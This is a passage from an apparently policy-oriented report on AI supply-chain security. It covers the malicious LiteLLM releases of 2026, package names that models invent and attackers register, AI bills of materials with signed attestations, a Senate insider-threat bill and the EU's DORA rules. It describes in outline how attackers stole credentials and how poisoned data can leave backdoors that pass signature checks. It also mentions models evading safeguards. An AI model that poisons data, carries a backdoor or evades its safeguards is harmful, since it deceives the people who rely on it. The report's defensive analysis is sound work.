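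Kelevitch makes the same objection about satellites. After the United States had American companies withhold images of the war, several Gulf governments presented their own satellites, or their allies', as the remedy. The United Arab Emirates developed its five radar satellites with Finland's ICEYE. Turkey's sharpest optical satellite came from European manufacturers, and Pakistan launches its satellites from China. "What the Gulf has done is change creditors," he writes. He suggests that Finland might yield to American pressure, citing the EU's agreement to delay its images of the Gulf of Oman. That example is weak, since the delay concerned the EU's own satellites and did not involve export controls.

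Kelevitch also concedes that the Emirates decide where their satellites point and that nobody in Washington can switch them off. The same is true of chips already in a data center. An export ban stops the next delivery, but the installed processors keep running until they wear out or become obsolete. A supplier can close a cloud account in minutes, whereas domestic hardware gives its owner months or years to find another source. For a user whose main worry is a crisis that lasts a few weeks, that extra time is worth paying for, even though the user still depends on the supplier.

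A fallback model like the crisis desk's, running on the ministry's own servers, would cover the period that matters most, provided that staff had practiced with it. It would also cost far less than a national industry, so a country may not need its own version of Nvidia or OpenAI. The model could not replace new satellite images, which a ministry cannot download in advance. To keep receiving them, the ministry needs contracts with companies in several countries, preferably countries whose governments are unlikely to agree to the same request to withhold them.

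Domestic control also means something different for customers outside the countries that build the systems. A European cloud would protect the ICC from an American president, but it would not have protected Nayara, because a European company would have had to comply with the EU's sanctions from the start.

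## Malicious code in the LiteLLM package

A ministry that owns its servers may still run code written by strangers on them. In March 2026, and again in October, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that many organizations use to reach language models. LiteLLM does the same job as the routing package used by the invented crisis desk.

### One package, many keys

Each model service has its own format for requests and answers. A program that uses LiteLLM writes every request in one standard form. LiteLLM translates it for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model on the user's own machines, sends it, and translates the answer back. A developer can build LiteLLM into a single program or run it as a gateway, a server that handles requests from all of an organization's programs. Teams also use the gateway to set budgets and keep logs (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war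 ein Credential-Stealer*).

A supplier identifies each customer by an API key, a secret string of characters sent with every request. Anyone who has the key can use the account. LiteLLM sends requests to all the services, so it needs a key for each. Keeping the keys together makes them easier to manage, but it also means a thief can find them all in one place. Keys can also leak by accident. In an incident that LiteLLM dated March 18, 2026, six days before the first attack, a logging fault could copy keys in readable form into records that administrators could open.

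Many users received LiteLLM without choosing it, because it came with other software that depends on it, such as tools for building AI agents. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* reports that 2,337 packages list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88 percent) set no limit that would have kept out the malicious versions.

### How the attackers got in

The March attack began with another tool, Trivy, a free scanner that developers run to find security flaws in their software. According to Akamai, a hacking group called TeamPCP stole a password-like token from the Trivy project and used it on March 19 to insert malicious code behind 76 of 77 version labels of a Trivy component. Any organization whose automated systems then ran that component risked exposing its own passwords.

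LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically as part of building new versions. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, say they believe the attack worked because their system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, ran it in the same environment as the steps that publish releases, and kept long-lived publishing passwords there. The compromised scanner could therefore read the passwords. The attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python users install packages. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a user who inspected it would not have found the malicious code.

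They published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. In 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

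A mistake by the attackers exposed the malicious code, which might otherwise have gone on stealing for much longer. In version 1.82.8, each copy of the code started Python again, which started another copy, until the machine crashed. One of the machines that crashed belonged to Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch. BestHub reports that he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work out within minutes what the package did, and then published a warning. The attackers tried to suppress the warning. According to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, they flooded the public discussion with automated comments and used maintainers' stolen accounts to close it.

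### How many users were at risk

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and BestHub gives 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads, and a cybersecurity alert from Britain's NHS Digital gives nearly three hours. The shorter times are hard to believe because, according to Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the problem 69 minutes after the first upload. PyPI hosted the package, so its figures are probably the most reliable.

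People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. The malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installations take the newest version. The estimate is rough because it compares one morning with a weekly average.

The number of downloads is also not the number of victims, because an automated system may install the same package hundreds of times a day on temporary machines, some of which hold no valuable secrets. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the releases may have exposed the passwords and keys of 2,500 organizations. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds a figure of 434,000 automated software pipelines.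 Both figures are better read as measures of possible exposure than as counts of break-ins.

### Mercor and its customers

The best-known victim is Mercor, an American company that hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade examples for training AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the end of March, Mercor confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it and thousands of other companies.

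Wired then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI confirmed that it was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data, but said that it had not stopped its projects with Mercor and that the breach had not affected its users' data.

Much of what people repeat about the breach comes from the attackers. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, a database and videos of interviews with contractors, and released samples. In its first statement, Mercor did not confirm that amount or explain how Lapsus$ had obtained data from an attack that researchers attributed to TeamPCP. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate what they hold, but AI companies would have had to investigate even a much smaller theft.

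Mercor's files could show a competitor which skills an AI company is trying to teach its models and how it grades their answers. A thief who could also alter training examples before the customer received them would be more dangerous. No public evidence suggests that this happened at Mercor. But the thief would not have to alter many, since Tan, Huang and Li found that about 50 poisoned examples were enough in their post-training experiments.

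The breach spread across parts of the supply chain that an auditor would normally examine separately. A token stolen at a security scanner led to a malicious code package, which led to a break-in at Mercor, a company that supplies data to model developers. A ministry that uses one of those developers' hosted models could have been affected without installing LiteLLM or signing a contract with Mercor.

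### A second compromise in October

After March, LiteLLM's developers separated the steps of their build process and moved to short-lived publishing keys. Seven months later, an attacker used the improved system to publish another malicious version.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file and noted that they needed to cancel the key, but nobody did. On October 10 the attacker used the key to enter the tool, where he found a token that gave him an owner's control over all the company's GitHub projects. The agents had needed the token only to propose code changes, but the company had not limited it to that task.

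The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. He used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it. Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in the company's office, but the developers had relaxed this rule that week so they could publish more often. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could probably have removed the rule himself.

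On October 21, LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published version 1.107.0. PyPI distributed it for an hour and 43 minutes. Ready-made copies of the whole gateway remained available for almost another hour, because staff had to wake the people who could remove them.

This version did more than the ones in March. Cornelißen reports that it also took the model suppliers' keys from the gateway's database. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, it also checked every hour for new code to download and run.

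Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, estimated 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was using stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models each account could reach. Wiz recognized this as a common crime in which thieves run AI services at the account holder's expense. By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from this release. Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

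Even a thief who wanted only free computing could use up the crisis desk's spending limit during an evacuation, or lead the supplier to suspend the desk's account for suspicious activity. A foreign intelligence service with the same access could read the questions in the gateway's logs, or use the hourly downloads to install code that changed the answers.

### Package names that models invent

Language models now write much of the code that chooses and installs packages, and they sometimes name a package that does not exist. An attacker who learns the invented name can register it, publish malicious code under it, and wait for someone to install the package on a model's advice. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

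*We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, reports how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the packages the models recommended with lists of real ones. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7 percent) were for nonexistent packages. The average rate was about 5 percent for commercial models and nearly 22 percent for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

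An invented name is of little use to an attacker unless the model is likely to repeat it, so Spracklen and colleagues reran a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. In 43 percent of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39 percent it never reappeared. An attacker could find the persistent names by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

In an earlier experiment, security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people act on such advice. He registered an empty package under the name "huggingface-cli", which models had invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in about three months. He also found the name in installation instructions published by Alibaba.

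The rates in Spracklen's study are now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2024 or earlier and wrote their code without looking anything up. Current coding agents can search the web, try to install a package and read the error message if the package doesn't exist. In 2025 the security company Trend Micro tested an early generation of such agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 100 web programming tasks. The agents invented fewer package names than models working alone, but still invented some. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so neither study gives a reliable rate for those in use at the end of 2026.

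Looking up a package name shows only that the package exists, so it does not protect against an invented name that an attacker has since registered. Better models do not remove this weakness. The agent would also need to check how old the package is, who publishes it and whether other projects use it.

A package with the correct name can be just as dangerous. LiteLLM is a real and popular package, but an agent that installed it on the morning of March 24 without specifying a version would have received malicious code. Agents can make this worse by installing software at any hour without a person checking what they install. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so its staff cannot examine each one before an agent finds it.

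### What would have stopped the attacks

Four common defenses bear on the LiteLLM attacks. Some are for the people who install a package and others for those who publish it.

| Defense | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users fix the exact version | Protects anyone who did not choose a new version that morning | The same |
| Users wait three days before installing a release | Protects them | Protects them |
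| Developers separate and limit keys | Keeps publishing passwords away from Trivy | Keeps the agent tool from exposing the owner's powers |
| Someone rebuilds the package from public source | Reveals the added code | Reveals the added code |

Developers fix versions with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package and a digital fingerprint of each file. In March this protected customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made gateway, because its developers had fixed the versions of the packages inside it. It would not have helped anyone who requested the gateway by the label "latest" in October, because that label pointed to the malicious copy.

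The fingerprint matters because a version number is only a label that can be moved to different code, and the attackers had moved 76 of Trivy's labels to malicious code. PyPI has made this kind of change harder on its own site by refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI statement that Willison quoted in July 2026.

Pinning a package to one version also preserves that version's flaws. In March, LiteLLM's developers advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to wait for a verified release. They later disclosed that the part of the gateway that checks API keys had a security flaw in every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A user who pinned version 1.82.6 and never updated it would have avoided the March attack but remained vulnerable to anyone exploiting this flaw.

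Waiting a few days to install new versions would have worked well in both attacks, because PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours. PyPI staff suggest waiting three days, except for urgent security fixes. But waiting also delays bug fixes. FutureSearch, whose engineer first reported the March attack, had made a habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM, and it later installed a version with a billing fault that the developers had corrected three weeks earlier.

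Delaying updates may be getting riskier. LiteLLM's developers now give some customers the most serious fixes privately before publishing them, because AI agents can study a public fix and quickly work out how to attack anyone who has not installed it. A user who waits three days to update as a precaution would be exposed to such attacks during that time.

Delay also works only if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. McMahon found it in March because his machine crashed. Automated scanners can find some malicious packages before anyone is harmed, but they are not reliable enough to replace people. OSV's record of the October release describes the malicious files in detail but also includes a result from an Amazon scanner that found nothing harmful in that version.

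Separate keys could have stopped both attacks at the start, because the Trivy scanner didn't need access to the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, and the experimental agent tool didn't need an owner's token. PyPI recommends publishing keys that expire soon after use, so a thief cannot save them for later. LiteLLM had adopted these by October, but the attacker took over the system that was allowed to request them.

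Users can apply the same principle. The crisis desk could give its gateway only the keys to its two models, set a low spending limit on each key, and keep the passwords for the imagery feed on another machine. It could also let the gateway connect only to its model suppliers, so that the malicious code could not have sent the keys it found to the attacker's address. That rule would have to apply to all of the machine's network traffic, because code running inside the gateway could ignore limits in the gateway's own settings.

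Rebuilding the package from its public source would have exposed both attacks if the build was reproducible, meaning the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the March versions contained code missing from the public source, and OSV found the same in October. Checking LiteLLM's signature would not have exposed the October attack, because the company's own system had signed the malicious file.

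Even so, rebuilding the package from its public source protects a user only if someone compares the result with the published file before the user installs it. An attacker with an owner's token could also have changed the public source. The rebuilt file would then have matched the malicious one, although the change would have been publicly visible and other developers might have noticed it.

Using fewer packages is a simpler protection. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the French developer Mistral's package for accessing its models. LiteLLM's users were safe from it because LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's service without using that package.

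A lock file and a three-day delay would take the crisis desk little effort and would have prevented both infections. The desk would still need a plan in case an infection got through. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every password and key on the machine as stolen and replace them all. The desk would have to do this with several suppliers at once, possibly at night and in the middle of an evacuation. Meanwhile, it could use its fallback model only if staff had already set up a way to reach it without the routing package.

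## AI bills of materials and signed records of origin

A lock file would have kept LiteLLM's malicious versions off the crisis desk's machines, but it covers only code. It doesn't show which model the code calls, which earlier model that one came from, or what data went into either. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, code and services in an AI system. A developer can sign the list so that a buyer can confirm who wrote it and which files it describes.

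### From software to AI

The AIBOM grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components with their versions and suppliers. Interest in SBOMs rose after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to a widely used network-management program. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the US government to begin asking its software suppliers for SBOMs, and that July the Commerce Department published the minimum they should contain. When a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging package, became public that December, organizations with a complete inventory could search it for Log4j, while others had to examine their programs one by one.

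Users of AI have also had trouble tracing what depends on a given model or dataset. The Department of Health and Human Services had to ask its employees what depended on Claude after the government had banned it, and nobody could list the models trained on the LAION-5B images. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, argued in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

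In June 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries set out a common concept for AI bills of materials in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, Germany's agency, 2025). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with 50 recommended fields in seven groups, which cover the record itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security measures and its performance. For a model, the fields include the producer, license, file hash and lineage, meaning any earlier models that the developer fine-tuned or distilled. For a dataset, they include where the data came from, how it was collected and labeled, and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or national security material.

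None of this is mandatory. The agencies also considered a field for how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the question through safety rules. The omission matters for decision support because a compromised model that translates news articles is much less dangerous than one whose output goes directly to a fire-control system.

The AI fields are added to the ordinary SBOM, whose minimum contents have also changed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) announces a replacement for the 2021 American list. It applies to AI software and to software that customers use over a network, and it advises buyers to request SBOMs. According to TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*, separate international guidance, first published in October 2025,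 warns about the risks of pretrained models and third-party datasets.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Most tools write these records in one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, and the G7 agencies do not prescribe either.

| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Linux Foundation | OWASP, a software security foundation |
| Original purpose | Tracking open-source licenses | Finding vulnerable components |
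| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 5962, 2021 | ECMA-424, 2024 |
| First version with AI fields | 3.0, in 2024 | 1.5, in 2023 |
| Models and datasets | Separate entries with links such as "trained on" and "tested on" | A model entry with a model card, which can refer to datasets |

SPDX's links work well for tracing a chain of parent models and datasets. CycloneDX has a section for listing outside services, their network addresses and the kinds of data they receive, which is useful for a system that uses a hosted model. The choice of format matters less than what the developer enters, because most of the AI fields are optional in both, and a valid record can contain almost nothing a buyer needs.

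### A record for one model

Suppose the crisis desk buys its fallback model from Harbor Software, an invented local company that fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models for diplomatic work. A short record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | How the desk could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Harbor Envoy 2.1 | Compare it with the order |
| Parent model | Qwen3-8B | Compare the parameters, which fine-tuning usually changes only slightly |
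| Datasets | 40,000 embassy reports for fine-tuning; pretraining data unknown | Search for traces of particular texts |
| Code | Names and exact versions of 35 packages | Compare them with the installed files |
| Services | None | Watch the machine's network traffic |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Read the parent model's license |
| File hash | SHA-256, 9f2c…e41b | Recompute it |
| Signature | Harbor Software, June 3, 2026 | Verify it with Harbor's public key |

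The dataset entry in an AI bill of materials is the hardest to check. DFRLab could show that a Meta model had memorized an RT article, but no one can reconstruct a full list of a model's training data from its parameters.

The last two lines depend on cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. Changing one parameter of the model gives a completely different hash. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find another file with the same hash by trial and error, far more than any computer could make.

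However, an intruder who breaks into Harbor's website could replace both the model and the hash published with it, and the two would still match. Harbor therefore signs the record, including the hash, with its private key. The ministry checks the signature with Harbor's public key, which it should have obtained earlier through a different channel.

An attestation applies the same technique to a specific claim. In the widely used in-toto format, it contains the file's hash, the type of claim, and the claim, such as "Harbor's build system produced this file from Qwen3-8B on June 2". The signature covers the hash and the claim together, so nobody can attach a favorable test report for one model to another.

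Before installing the model, the desk's software would go through these steps:

1. It copies the model to an isolated machine, computes the hash and compares it with the record.
2. It verifies Harbor's signature on the record.
3. It verifies the signature on each attestation and confirms that the attestation contains the same hash.
4. It applies the ministry's rules, for example that the parent model must not be on a banned list and that the file format must not allow hidden code to run.
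5. It installs the model, holds it for a person to examine, or rejects it, and logs the reason.

If all of this succeeds, the ministry knows that it has the file Harbor described and that someone with Harbor's key vouched for it, but not that the description is true or the model is safe. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had a valid signature. A model with a backdoor from poisoned training data would also pass, because the backdoor would already be in the model when Harbor computed the hash. To look for such a backdoor, the ministry would need behavioral tests and trigger searches.

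Hashes and signatures help more once someone has discovered a problem. If researchers find 250 poisoned documents in a dataset, every organization with complete records can search them for the dataset's hash and learn within minutes which of its models to withdraw. Sigstore, a free signing service, records each signature in a public log, so a company can also detect a thief signing in its name by looking for signatures it did not make.

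### Two systems from 2026

The steps above resemble the "promotion gate" proposed in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026). The gate would check every model, dataset and package before it enters the machines an organization uses for training or daily work. It would read claims about how each item was produced (the data, code, settings and hardware) and how to run it safely, such as whether it contains code or needs network access. It would then allow, quarantine or block the item.

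In the worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code when someone opens it. The gate quarantines the model and lists what the publisher would have to supply, such as a signature or a safer format. If the team then opens the model on an isolated machine and it tries to contact an unknown address, the gate blocks it.

Tan and colleagues have not reported any tests. They plan to try the gate on a compromised package, malicious models collected from Hugging Face and models with backdoors, and to measure the share of attack steps that trigger an alarm from at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything unsigned would do well on that measure without recognizing any attacks, so they also plan to count false alarms and the exceptions staff make to the rules. Exceptions would matter a great deal to the crisis desk, where an officer who urgently needs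 a replacement model will be tempted to release one from quarantine.

The tools a gate uses also become part of the supply chain it protects. In March 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, one of the scanners that Tan and colleagues list as current practice.

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues built and tried a working system, described in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026). It extends CycloneDX for secure facilities where researchers analyze sensitive data such as medical records. The software lists the installed packages before a job starts, records which packages and models load while the job runs, and looks up known security flaws. It then hashes each result and binds the hashes to the record.

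They tested it in a simulated facility with a model that predicts cancer outcomes, and compared it with keeping records by hand and with an ordinary SBOM. They report 98.7 percent fidelity when they repeated the work elsewhere and compared the records and results byte by byte. When it matched packages to known flaws, 96.2 percent of its warnings were right, but this figure, its precision, doesn't measure how many flaws it missed. It also reduced manual oversight by 63 percent.

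These are good results for record-keeping, but the test used a model built from decision trees, which is much smaller and easier to rerun exactly than a large language model. The test also did not measure whether the records would stop an attacker. The link between a result and the model that produced it may be the most useful part for decision support. If the crisis desk's software recommended a road that was blocked, investigators could find out months later which model and version wrote the summary.

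Neither project solves the problem of tracking a model's ancestry when it is complicated. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and similar systems cannot yet represent the family tree of a merged model. An attestation about the last step would be valid but would omit most of the model's history.

### How complete published records are

The largest measurement is Erfan, Ryan and Rahman's *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026). They collected data on 2.9 million Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used an OWASP tool to generate a CycloneDX record from each model's page. The records therefore show what publishers had disclosed where software could find it, not what they would have given a customer who asked.

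The tool scores each record out of 100:

score = P × (20r + 20m + 20b + 30c + 10e)

Here r is the share of required fields that are present, m the share of general metadata, b of basic facts about the model, c of the model card and e of links to outside material. P is a penalty of up to about a quarter for missing important fields. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

Even 54.3 overstates what publishers disclosed. The required fields, such as the format's name and the record's serial number, were present in every record because the tool writes them itself, and they are worth 20 points. No model scored below 46.6, so the documentation that publishers wrote accounts for a range of only about 22 points. The individual fields are more informative:

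| Information in the record | Share of models |
|---|---|
| License | 73.1% |
| Link to source code | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every record had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A buyer who checks only that the fields are filled in would miss this.

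The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use or ethical considerations for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because many Hugging Face pages have a section on intended use. Several other fields that were always empty come from SPDX's vocabulary, while the tool writes CycloneDX. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The figures for licenses and datasets are more trustworthy, since publishers can enter both as standard labels that software reads easily.

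On those figures, a buyer would learn of any training dataset for only two models in five. Even then, the entry may list the fine-tuning data but not the much larger pretraining corpus. Only 6.5 percent of the models had a license, a dataset and a paper, and 19 percent had none of the three. Erfan and colleagues left out models with 100 downloads or fewer, which are probably documented no better.

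None of the fields in their results records a parent model. That is the field a ministry most needs if it wants to exclude certain developers or find every descendant of a model with a known flaw.

### Honesty, secrecy and silent changes

An AIBOM is usually the supplier's description of its own product. A company could leave a Chinese parent model out of the record and sign it anyway. The signature still has some value, because the company cannot later deny having made the statement, and a false statement in a contract can lead to a lawsuit, but this will not deter a hostile intelligence service.

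Several research systems try to produce the record without relying on the supplier to write it. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which generates and signs the record during training, and two others, Atlas and Laminator, which use special hardware to certify the steps. With such systems, a developer could prove that a particular program trained a model on data with a particular hash. This would make it much harder to lie about the procedure, but it would not show that the data was clean. The buyer would also have to trust the hardware's maker, which becomes another supplier.

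Closed developers seldom name their data sources. They treat their choice of data as a trade secret, and a detailed list could help copyright holders sue them. The EU's AI Act limits this secrecy by requiring companies to publish a summary of the training content of any general-purpose model they put on the European market, including open-weight models. The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies with older models have until August 2027 to comply.

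Developers use the European Commission's template for the summary to report the approximate amount of each kind of data, the names of large public datasets, and whether they trained on users' data or the output of other AI models. Most developers must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, but small companies may list fewer.

The crisis desk could use such a summary to check whether a model relied heavily on one country's state media. The summary would rarely reveal a targeted attack, because a site with 250 poisoned documents would be far too small to appear. A complete list would help defenders more, but attackers could also use it to find expired domains to buy, as Carlini and colleagues did with public image lists.

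The United States may adopt its own disclosure rule. A bipartisan bill from spring 2026 would require developers of the largest models to publish certain information about how they train them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

Outside auditors could check a developer's claims without making its secrets public. They could inspect the training data under a confidentiality agreement, then give buyers a signed attestation that contains the model's hash. The AI Act already allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But no auditor can read trillions of tokens, so an audit would have to rely on samples and on the developer's own tools. An audit is therefore better evidence that a developer follows its stated procedures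 than that its data hasn't been poisoned.

Hosted models pose a more basic difficulty because the customer never receives a file. The G7 agencies tell anyone filling in the record to enter "unknown" for the hash if they do not have the model, so the crisis desk's record for its main model would lack the one entry the desk could verify by itself. The supplier could replace the model overnight and the record would look the same. The retrieval archive has a similar problem, since new articles arrive all day and change the answers even though the model stays the same.

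A customer can reduce the problem by contract. Some suppliers offer dated versions of their models and announce when they will retire them. The desk could require notice of any change and rerun a fixed set of questions every day to detect unannounced changes. The record should also list the service's address and what data is sent to it, as the G7 fields provide. Contract terms are outside an AIBOM's scope, and EU banks must enter their technology contracts in a separate register.

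In principle, a supplier could also prove which model it is running. Apple does something close to this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. Before a phone sends a request, it checks a hardware-signed statement that the server is running software listed in a public log. An AI company could put a model's hash in such a statement and keep the model itself secret. The ministry would know when the model changed but could not examine the new one.

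### The Senate bill of October 2026

A signature shows that someone with the right key approved a model, so its value depends on who inside the company can obtain the key or change the model before it is signed. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

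The rules would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million that also meet certain other conditions. These companies would have to report:

- their security practices and who has access to their models' parameters and training;
- suspected incidents, including theft, sabotage and unauthorized access;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions that nobody had asked for.

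Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model within seven days of finding the problem material, so a slow internal assessment could delay the report.

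As Vincent describes it, the bill would complement an AIBOM rather than require one, because its duties concern people and events and do not include listing components. Companies would have to tell the Pentagon about an engineer who had tampered with a model, which no hash could reveal if the tampering happened before the model was signed. But as with an AIBOM, the companies would supply and certify the information themselves.

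The $100 million threshold also leaves much of the supply chain outside the rules. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies were each worth up to $200 million, so they would probably qualify if the regulations count a contract's maximum value. The developers of a free package such as LiteLLM would not be covered, and neither would the maker of an open-weight model that a contractor downloaded for free. Even if the rules did cover packages, 72 hours would be too slow to protect users from an attack, since the LiteLLM attacker was using stolen logins the same day.

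The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on October 8. Its ideas could also become law through the annual defense authorization act. In an interview with Fox, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described a similar reporting duty as part of that act. In June, Jackson (2026) had offered a much weaker text in the House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would have the Pentagon issue security guidance for AI contractors, but it would expressly let them ignore the guidance and would not require them to report anything.

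## Supplier registers and exit plans under the EU's DORA law

While the Senate bill would make AI suppliers report to the Pentagon, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, makes customers keep records of their suppliers. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other regulated financial companies since January 17, 2025. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, these firms must be able to withstand and recover from any disruption to their information and communication technology (ICT). DORA focuses more on who provides each service and how the firm would manage without it than on a system's components.

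### What a bank has to record

DORA requires each firm it covers to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and to mark those that support "critical or important" functions, roughly the functions whose failure would seriously harm the firm or its customers. Supervisors can demand the whole register at any time.

The register also covers suppliers' suppliers. The detailed rules, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), give rank 1 to a company that signs a contract with the bank, rank 2 to that company's subcontractor, and so on. For a critical function, the bank must list every subcontractor whose failure would impair the service. Suppose a bank buys a fraud-detection program from a software company, which sends difficult cases to a model that another company hosts in a rented cloud. The cloud company has rank 3, and the bank may discover that it already depends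 on that company for payments. The bank also records each supplier's headquarters country and ultimate parent company.

The bank then judges how badly it needs each service and how easily it could replace the supplier. The official form, also on EUR-Lex, includes these fields:

| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| How soon the function must be running again | A number of hours |
| How replaceable the supplier is | Not substitutable, highly complex, medium complexity, easy |
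| Whether the bank could take the work back | Easy, difficult, highly complex |
| Effect of losing the service | Low, medium, high, not assessed |
| Alternative supplier identified | Yes, no, not assessed |
| Exit plan | Yes, no |

This assessment has no field for how long replacing a supplier would take. A bank can enter that payments must resume within four hours, that replacing the supplier would be "highly complex" and that an exit plan exists, but a supervisor still can't tell from the entry whether the exit would take a week or two years.

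The law requires more of an exit plan than the form does. The firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or the service to its customers. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and work to them, and test the plan "sufficiently", a term open to wide interpretation. Contracts for critical functions must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves.

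DORA separately requires firms to test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Suppliers take part where necessary, and several firms can share one test of a common supplier. A simulated attack can reveal weak defenses, but a bank could pass one without ever having switched to a substitute.

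### Oversight of critical suppliers

The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets can designate a supplier as critical to the whole financial sector. They consider how much damage its failure would do, how important the firms that rely on it are, and how hard it is to replace. They also count reliance through subcontractors. One of the three then becomes the supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes.

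The penalties are modest. If a supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal, for at most six months. A company that refused for the whole period would pay at most about half a percent of its annual revenue. A supplier that cooperates with an inspection but rejects the recommendations does not face these fines. Instead, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend the service or end their contracts, after giving them time to carry out their exit plans. This threat is therefore credible only if the firms can manage without the supplier.

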